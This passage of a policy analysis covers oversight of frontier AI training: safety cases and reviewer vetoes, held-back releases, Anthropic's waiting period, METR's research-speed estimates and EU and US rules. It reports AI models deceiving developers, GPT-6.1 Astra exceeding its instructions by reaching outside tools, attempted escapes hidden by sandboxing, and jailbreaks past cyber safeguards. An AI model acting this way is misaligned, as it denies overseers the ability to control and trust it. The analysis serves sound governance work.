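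*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review. The safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the group that wrote it then looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If staff later discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

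One model may generate training data for another or grade its attempts. If the first model turns out to be deceptive, stopping its run does not remove its influence on the second. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace all such uses so that they can undo the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Tracing is especially important when training continues during tests. If a model graded three other runs while its day-50 checkpoint was in testing, a bad result could force the company to discard work in four runs. A developer can limit this loss by keeping the model's outputs out of other training until the result is in.

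Safety cases for AI are still immature. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work in other industries, although practitioners there mostly consider them effective. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

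OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they require the document before training continues, but they cover only RL. Feakins and colleagues criticise splitting a safety case by training stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, the choice of pretraining data can affect how readily a model cheats in RL. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

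### Reviews between stages

In November, OpenAI described safety reviews that extend the checks beyond RL. During the research stage, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment.

OpenAI reviews a model before internal deployment, which greatly increases the model's access. Models used by employees can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so safety depends more on alignment and less on the sandbox than it did before. In this review, OpenAI replays records of real coding work to see how the model behaves, and tests whether it evades safety restrictions. Before release, the company runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and looks again at the alerts from internal use. Each review can therefore include evidence that was not available for the previous one.

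A model stays in the research stage throughout RL, so only the September procedure applies to a long training run. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after testing, which is good evidence that its checks can stop a release. But stopping a release is easier than stopping a training run, because the training is already complete and no cluster has to sit idle.

### What would let a review stop a run

The most important choice is what happens if reviewers don't make a decision. If training continues until someone objects, a slow or undecided reviewer has the same effect as a favourable one. An approval that expires on a fixed date, or after a fixed amount of further training, means the team has to persuade the reviewers again to keep the run going. The safety case should also name the findings that would end the approval early. Otherwise, a team that wants to continue can explain away each bad result.

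On paper, the veto is a real change. Under the OpenAI framework of April 2025, the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, whereas under the September guidelines a single reviewer can stop a run. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run, at least one will recognise it 87.5% of the time, but a majority will do so only 50% of the time. Individual vetoes also stop more safe runs, about 27% of them if each reviewer independently objects to 10%.

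In practice the reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they are all senior managers of the same company, working to the same launch dates. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold all the power. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to an earlier version of the company's policy, proposed requiring four groups to approve any training past a checkpoint and giving each an emergency stop. It compared this with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise against the launch but not prevent it.

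Pressure from release dates is a documented problem at OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, blames the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI's guidelines would make safety cases and incident response part of the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for a run. That helps only if leaders who stop a run don't lose more for missing the launch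 date than they gain for their safety work.

Reviewers also need the right evidence. The guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do, and for auditors to have enough access to check the claims in a safety case. thezvi notes that the guidelines omit blocked attempts at misconduct, which he would count as incidents. Otherwise a model could try to escape more often each week while the incident record stayed empty, and reviewers would think the model was behaving well when the sandbox was stopping it.

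Outsiders have little evidence so far of how the procedure works in practice. OpenAI said in September that it was still implementing the recommendations, and it does not appear to have disclosed any case of a reviewer using the veto to stop a run.

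## Holding back a model's use while training continues

A developer can limit who uses a new model without stopping its training run. Customers keep using the older model, which has already been tested. The company gives up some income and some help with its own research, but its chips stay in use.

### Levels of access

Holding back a model's use while training continues is technically easy because the company serves customers from a fixed copy of the weights, which further training does not change. The company can release the new model to more people in stages.

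| Who may use the new model | Risks this reduces | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Testers only | Misuse by customers; unauthorised actions in the company's everyday work | Unauthorised actions during tests |
| Some employees, for selected tasks | Misuse by customers; unauthorised actions in the most sensitive systems | Unauthorised actions within the permitted tasks |
| Selected outside organisations | Misuse by the general public | Misuse by a partner, or by anyone who gets hold of a partner's access |
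| Everyone, with some abilities blocked | Misuse of the blocked abilities | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the block |

These limits don't make the training itself safer. The model can still act on real computers during RL, and thieves can still copy the weights. Limits on use therefore work best when users are the main danger and the company has either finished training the model or contained the rest of the run well.

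### Models that companies held back in 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In April, thezvi explained in *Claude Mythos* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that if it had been generally available, anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model first to companies that could repair such flaws.

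Amodei has said Anthropic lost much of its lead because of the four-month hold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he also claims that the hold gave many companies a head start on AI with powerful hacking abilities. That head start was limited, since Constantin notes that by October Anthropic was saying the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits.

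The commercial cost may have been smaller than it looks. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued in April that a shortage of computing capacity probably also influenced the decision. Anthropic was already restricting some heavy uses of Claude at the time. If it could not have served Mythos to everyone anyway, it lost less revenue by waiting. Limited access failed at least once. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unauthorised group on the chat platform Discord got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

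OpenAI released Astra widely but limited what most people could do with it. It first let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests from everyone else. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and account monitoring to catch the rest. It set no end date for the limits.

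OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a customer's own software calls the model through the API, the task stops.

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi, it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. A cyber filter does little to prevent this, since the user may have done nothing wrong.

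OpenAI did not publish the cost of the cancellation. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed about seven weeks later. The company hoped to reuse the base model, the product of pretraining, for further RL. It lost some time and the RL specific to GPT-6.1, but kept the most expensive part of the work. Altman called the decision normal practice because the model would not have been good for users.

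Anthropic's November hold on general release is the hardest to assess, because the company has not published a start date, a target for the misuse classifiers it wants to improve first or an estimate of lost revenue. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* concludes that the products Anthropic sells this quarter arrived on schedule. If so, the hold has cost little so far, though that will change if it lasts for months.

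A hold on release also leaves the company free to use the model internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, and models of this kind were speeding up its research. Anthropic separately decided to delay the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

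### When a model is already in service

Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than never releasing it, because customers have already started building on it. Anthropic had to do this in June 2026, three days after it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and it ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

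The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took effect at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and service resumed the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

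Anthropic added a classifier instead of retraining the model. The classifier recognises the reported technique and, according to Anthropic, blocks it more than 99% of the time. When the system blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Cloud services such as Amazon's got the model back later, and for the first week subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it.

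The restored service was worse for some users. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and attributed the drop to requests being sent to the older model instead. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* cautions that nobody has independently verified these results.

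Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, so the shutdown removed little danger. It added that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, but its point about jailbreaks is sound because no developer has shown that its safeguards resist all of them. A rule for withdrawing models has to depend on how much harm the jailbreak makes possible.

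For customers, the older model is the main protection. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check how deeply they had built such models into their tools and to plan for continuity. A business needs a second model that it has already tried on its own tasks, and software that switches to it automatically. Otherwise the switch can cause failures, because an older model may need different instructions or may be unable to handle the longest tasks.

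Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model after several months would do far more damage, since models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. This is a strong reason to finish the slow tests before release, even if the delay annoys customers.

### The waiting period

Limiting customers' use of a new model does not prevent it from helping to build its successor. If each model speeds up work on the next, the time between models can shrink until people don't have time to understand one before the next arrives. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds a better version of itself without human involvement. Amodei says today's models cannot do this but may be able to in the near future.

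Anthropic announced a partial remedy on 30 November. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt from the wait. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period.

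Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait also gives people time to look for faults that the model could pass on. A deceptive model that writes training code or designs graders could influence its successor in ways that are hard to trace. A model that makes subtle mistakes could do the same by accident.

Research continues during the wait with the old model, so the cost is much smaller than the length of the wait suggests. Suppose research runs at speed *a* with the old model and *b* with the new one. In a wait of *w* days, staff complete *wa* units of work. With the new model they would have needed only *wa*/*b* days for it, so the delay is

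delay = *w* − *wa*/*b* = *w*(1 − *a*/*b*)

Assuming *a* is 1.3 and *b* is 1.5, each day of waiting loses 0.13 days of research. A 14-day wait then loses about 2 days, a 60-day wait 8 days and a 90-day wait 12 days. At the assumed $20 million for each day the next model is late, a 14-day wait costs about $37 million and a 90-day wait $240 million. By comparison, stopping the earlier example run for 14 days cost $390 million with a quarter of its compute wasted.

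The delay depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, and grows with it. If a new model made research three times as fast as the old one did, a 90-day wait would delay research by 60 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when each model is a modest improvement, and much more when one brings a sudden jump. This is useful because people most need time to study a model when there is a sudden jump.

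With four frontier models a year and the same assumed speeds, waits of 14, 60 and 90 days after each one would delay research by about 7, 32 and 48 days a year. A 90-day wait would end just as the next model arrived, so capability researchers would always be working one generation behind.

### What METR found about research speed

The best outside evidence on these speeds comes from METR. Anthropic gave it internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff between 12 August and 29 October. METR's report of 5 November estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks gave an estimate of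 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though it considered that share very uncertain. Most of the help came from models assisting researchers rather than working alone.

These figures do not directly give *a* and *b*, because they describe a year in which staff used several models. But if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it raised the speed of progress to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. If four successive models had contributed equally, each would have multiplied the speed by 1.16. The assumed step from 1.3 to 1.5 is a factor of 1.15, so the worked example is close to METR's central estimate. At the low and high ends of METR's range, a 90-day wait would delay progress by about 5 and 19 days, respectively,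 instead of 12.

The table shows how much the answer changes under less even assumptions.

| Assumed speeds with the old and new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and 1.5 | 2 days | 8 days | 12 days |
| 1 and 1.8 (the whole year's gain from AI comes from one model) | 6 days | 27 days | 40 days |
| 6 and 12 (employees' own estimates) | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

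The last row is the least reliable. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individual tasks twelvefold does not speed up a company twelvefold. METR (2026) had similarly found in May that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report was too small and coarse to support much of a conclusion.

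Other estimates are lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic had estimated 1.5 times or more in its document on Claude Opus 5.5. METR's figure could be too high, because its index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also understate the future speed-up if AI takes over more of the research.

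Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave lawmakers to choose the length of a waiting period without the data they need to estimate its cost.

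### Policing the exemptions

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and that nobody outside the company checks the 14 days or sees which jobs used the new model. Even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to separate safety research from other work. Repairing a grader that rewards cheating makes a model safer, but it also makes RL more effective, as does finding out why a model fails on long tasks.

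Under the formula, a loose exemption that lets a share *e* of capability research use the new model multiplies the delay by (1 − *e*). If half of the research is exempt, a 90-day wait delays the next generation by 6 days instead of 12.

A company could answer part of this objection by restricting the new model to named projects and logging every job that uses it. Embedded evaluators could then sample the log and, without publishing what the projects were about, report whether the company kept to the rule. This depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see. thezvi doubts that companies are giving evaluators the employee-like access the companies promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

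The rule has two other gaps that a log would not close. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, so it could classify a borderline one as a minor update. A wait that starts at the end of training also needs to cover late checkpoints, which may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A law could address both gaps, for example by applying the wait to any version of a model that scores above a set threshold.

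### Whether the period is long enough

Fourteen days is short compared with the tests described earlier. In that time, SecureBio could have found the worst fault in GPT-6.2 Astra but not finished its report on the corrected versions, and some abilities take testers months to discover.

Amodei replies in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. The small loss of research time supports lengthening it. If waiting 14 days sets research back by only 2 days, Anthropic could double the wait and lose about 2 more.

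Critics also call the legal version too long, and Freedom Bunker argues that 60 to 90 days is a large share of any American developer's lead because these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That would be true if research stopped during the wait, but at the speeds assumed above, a single 90-day wait uses up 12 days of a lead. The yearly total of 48 days would matter more to a company whose rivals did not have to wait.

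A longer wait before using a model helps only if people study the model during that time. Before the wait begins, testers can start work on checkpoints and agree with the company on which results would extend it. Without such an agreement, the wait ends on a fixed date whatever the testers have found, and the company starts using the model to help develop its successor.

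## What laws and proposed laws require during training

No law in force in the European Union, California or New York expressly lets an official stop a training run. The EU comes closest to requiring tests during training, but its code is voluntary and lets each company choose its own test dates. California and New York mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. In November 2026, Amodei proposed letting the US government block training.

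| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Test during training? | Can an official stop training? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Yes for companies that sign the Code, at points they choose | Not expressly | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
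| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | No legal duty | No | None |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The article covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it, but it doesn't set a date for any test.

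A company must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice can be due before training starts. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply.

According to European Commission guidance, the EU AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are located. If a company trains a model in the United States and keeps it for its own research, the model may therefore fall outside the Act until the company offers it in the EU.

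Only the Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office, and it can demand a provider's technical documents, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Its strongest powers began on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, it can request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

None of these measures mentions training. The Commission could argue that suspending a training run is a way to reduce a systemic risk, since Article 55 covers risks from development. A provider could reply that the most drastic measures named in the Act all concern the market. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

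Even if the Commission is right, the procedure is slow enough that a 100-day training run could easily end first. The Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the company before making the request.

For a company with an assumed turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine for ignoring a request would be $1.5 billion, more than most of the earlier cost estimates for a two-week pause.

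### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, contains the only testing duty in these rules that clearly applies during training. Signatories must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points, which may depend on time, training compute or stage of development, and must justify the choice in a written framework. Either a test at every doubling of compute or one at the end of pretraining could satisfy this. Signatories must also complete a slower, more thorough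 assessment before putting the model on the market, and repeat it if something undermines their reasons for thinking the model safe.

Signatories to the Code also promise to proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must add safeguards and assess the model again before continuing. On paper, a bad result during training is therefore a reason to pause, but the company, not the AI Office, writes the criteria and decides whether it has met them.

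A company that judges a risk acceptable must leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, a requirement that fits parallel testing well. In the earlier 21-day example, the company would have to explain why its margin covers the 42% extra training the model received before the testers reported.

Under the Code, companies should give evaluators adequate time. Its appendix suggests, as an indication only, that 20 business days or more is enough for most methods. SecureBio had 15 business days to evaluate GPT-6.2 Astra. The appendix applies to the thorough assessments, so it does not lengthen the quick tests during training.

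After release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for the public than those METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI, but they apply too late to affect a training run.

The AI Office normally receives a full report on the model by the time it goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so customers may have the model for three weeks before regulators see all the evidence. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a slow review does not delay the release.

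Incident reports can reach the AI Office sooner, because the duty to file them also covers a model's whole life. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would plausibly qualify. It has two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, so the rule doesn't reward companies for monitoring well or searching old transcripts quickly.

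The experts who led the drafting of the chapter doubted that the Commission had enough staff and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the rules with 5 to 15 companies in mind, but they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, its specialists may spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

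### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI interprets the duty to test during training narrowly in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with both the EU Code and California's SB 53. Signatories to the Code must assess risk continuously, but OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations. It gives two example triggers, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, and neither sets a test at a fixed point in a training run.

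OpenAI's framework applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the danger is that the model might get around human oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it may approve the model for continued development and internal use. The framework does not say that OpenAI will halt training when the risk is too high, although the Code allows development to proceed only if the risk is acceptable.

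OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Like the Code, OpenAI makes an exception if a more capable model is less than a month from release. A company that releases models often could use this exception repeatedly, though each new model would need its own report.

The framework may also have needed revision once OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. The Code requires a company's scale for each risk to include at least one level that the model has not reached. The highest cyber level in the May framework is Tier 3, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If Astra's rating puts it in Tier 3, OpenAI needs a Tier 4 or another measure that the Code allows.

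OpenAI now requires safety cases before frontier RL runs, which goes well beyond its published account of its legal duties. In September 2026 Altman argued that older safety frameworks had focused on the deployment of finished models and that the industry now had to turn to safety during development, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. It is unclear which regulator could object if OpenAI stopped writing these safety cases.

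### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it.

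The law requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, so some events during training are reportable.

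California's SB 53 does not require a test at any point in a training run, and it gives no agency the power to stop a run. The state came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required that developers, before they began training a model, have the ability to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty. If compute for a large run costs $30 million a day, as assumed earlier, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals the cost of 48 minutes of training. The legal expense and reputational damage of a lawsuit would probably deter developers more than the penalty.

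SB 53 requires a developer to keep the promises it publishes in its framework, so it can make a promise to test during training enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to promise little. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and sees this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". OpenAI also has two frameworks. A separate legal document isn't necessarily misleading, but stricter promises are harder to enforce if they appear only in the voluntary document.

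New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. After amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, it also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not training one. The amendments removed this ban.

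In June 2026, Amodei argued that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later that month covered only finished models. It shows that the federal government can act quickly without an AI statute, and that it may do so with little procedure.

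The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei has praised it for promoting steps similar to embedded evaluators. An auditor could look at training under the accord, but it is voluntary, so nobody can use it to order a company to test a checkpoint or stop a run.

### Amodei's proposal

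Anthropic's earlier proposals focused on finished models and general risk reporting. Under its June 2026 framework, developers would issue a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The Decoder reported that Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The framework also included authority to block risky models.

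Amodei's essay of 30 November extends these ideas to training. Stanton (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company would assess the risks each time it began training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests for biological and cyber dangers, loss of control and other threats to national security. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

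Under the same proposal, the government could block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process so that they are not arbitrary or secret. That is a reasonable demand, given the experience with Fable 5.

The fifth principle would tie the pace of development to progress in safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Unlike with the power to block an unacceptable risk, an agency would not have to show that a particular run was dangerous, only that the model had passed a limit and the safeguards had not kept up.

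Amodei calls the essay an early outline, and it leaves the hardest drafting to Congress. Congress would have to specify when a company must update the risk assessment it made at the start of a run, perhaps before RL begins or when a checkpoint exceeds the forecast. It would also have to define "unacceptable" and decide whether training may continue while the agency deliberates.

thezvi supports independent audits of the risk assessments but asks who would do them and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that an unwilling company would find difficult to game. His objection to mandatory testing is similar: the leading companies already test their models, so a requirement to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The power to block would supply the consequences, provided the agency had the expertise and the political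 support to use it.

Amodei would also let states go further than a federal law in most areas. Companies that complied with the federal law would still be liable for harm they caused by not taking reasonable care. Liability gives a company a reason to stop a run that no regulator has examined, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

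No such law is likely to be in force when Anthropic starts its next pretraining run in January. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress that month and have promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

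### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

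OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. The test for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he wanted developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring that each threshold would require.

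Because perplexity improves throughout pretraining, this proposal could produce a blocking test in the middle of a run. If a model reached a threshold on day 60 of 100, the developer would have to stop unless it had already shown that its safeguards were good enough. A developer that could forecast the date would have good reason to start preparing that evidence early.

The measure is weaker in RL because RL can teach a model to carry out attacks without making it better at predicting text. A compute trigger is weaker in RL for much the same reason. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Because the figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, outsiders cannot verify them.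 The other evaluations would therefore have to provide most of the evidence during RL.

The larger gap is enforcement. OpenAI doesn't say who would set the thresholds, who would judge the safeguards or what part governments would play. A regulator could adopt the idea, but the published version gives nobody the power to stop OpenAI or anyone else.

### Who bears the delay

Any law that lets officials interrupt training has to settle what happens before they reach a decision. Legislators can choose from four basic designs.

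| Design | While the regulator is undecided | Who bears the cost of a slow decision | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Training waits | The developer and its customers | Approval of new drugs in the US |
| Notification with a right to object | Training waits until a deadline, then may start | The developer before the deadline, the public after it | Permission to begin drug trials in the US |
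| Continuous supervision | Training continues | The public | Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants |
| Audit afterwards | Training has usually finished | The public | The EU's reports on released models |

Suppose a regulator takes 10 days longer than planned to review a run. Under the earlier assumptions, waiting for approval would cost the developer $27.5 million a day, or $275 million in total. If training went ahead instead, the expected harm over those 10 days would be $100 million with strong containment and $600 million with doubtful containment. Whether training should wait for approval by default therefore depends on the containment, and a law could require approval only for runs that fail a containment standard.

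Prior approval gives the developer a strong incentive to submit complete evidence, but it gives the regulator less reason to hurry, because critics can blame the regulator far more easily for approving a dangerous run than for delaying a safe one. Under notification, the regulator must act before a deadline to stop a run. An agency with too few specialists may let the deadline pass without understanding the run, and the developer can make this more likely by submitting a long and confusing file.

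In the US, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency objects. The FDA can also halt a trial already under way. Overseeing a drug trial resembles overseeing AI training more closely than approving a finished drug does, because the regulator is controlling an experiment before anyone knows its results.

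Continuous supervision suits reinforcement learning best because the model, its tasks and its containment all change during a run. Evaluators working inside the company could do much of this supervision, but METR's agreement with OpenAI gives METR no power to delay training. A supervisor with that power could order a short stop after an alert and decide later whether to extend it. Supervisors who work inside one company for years may become reluctant to challenge it, so the supervising agency would need to rotate them.

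Audits after the training run cause the least delay. They can reveal false statements and safeguards that were documented but never implemented, and a company that expects an audit may be more careful during the run. However, audits can't undo harm the model has already done.

### What drug-review deadlines show

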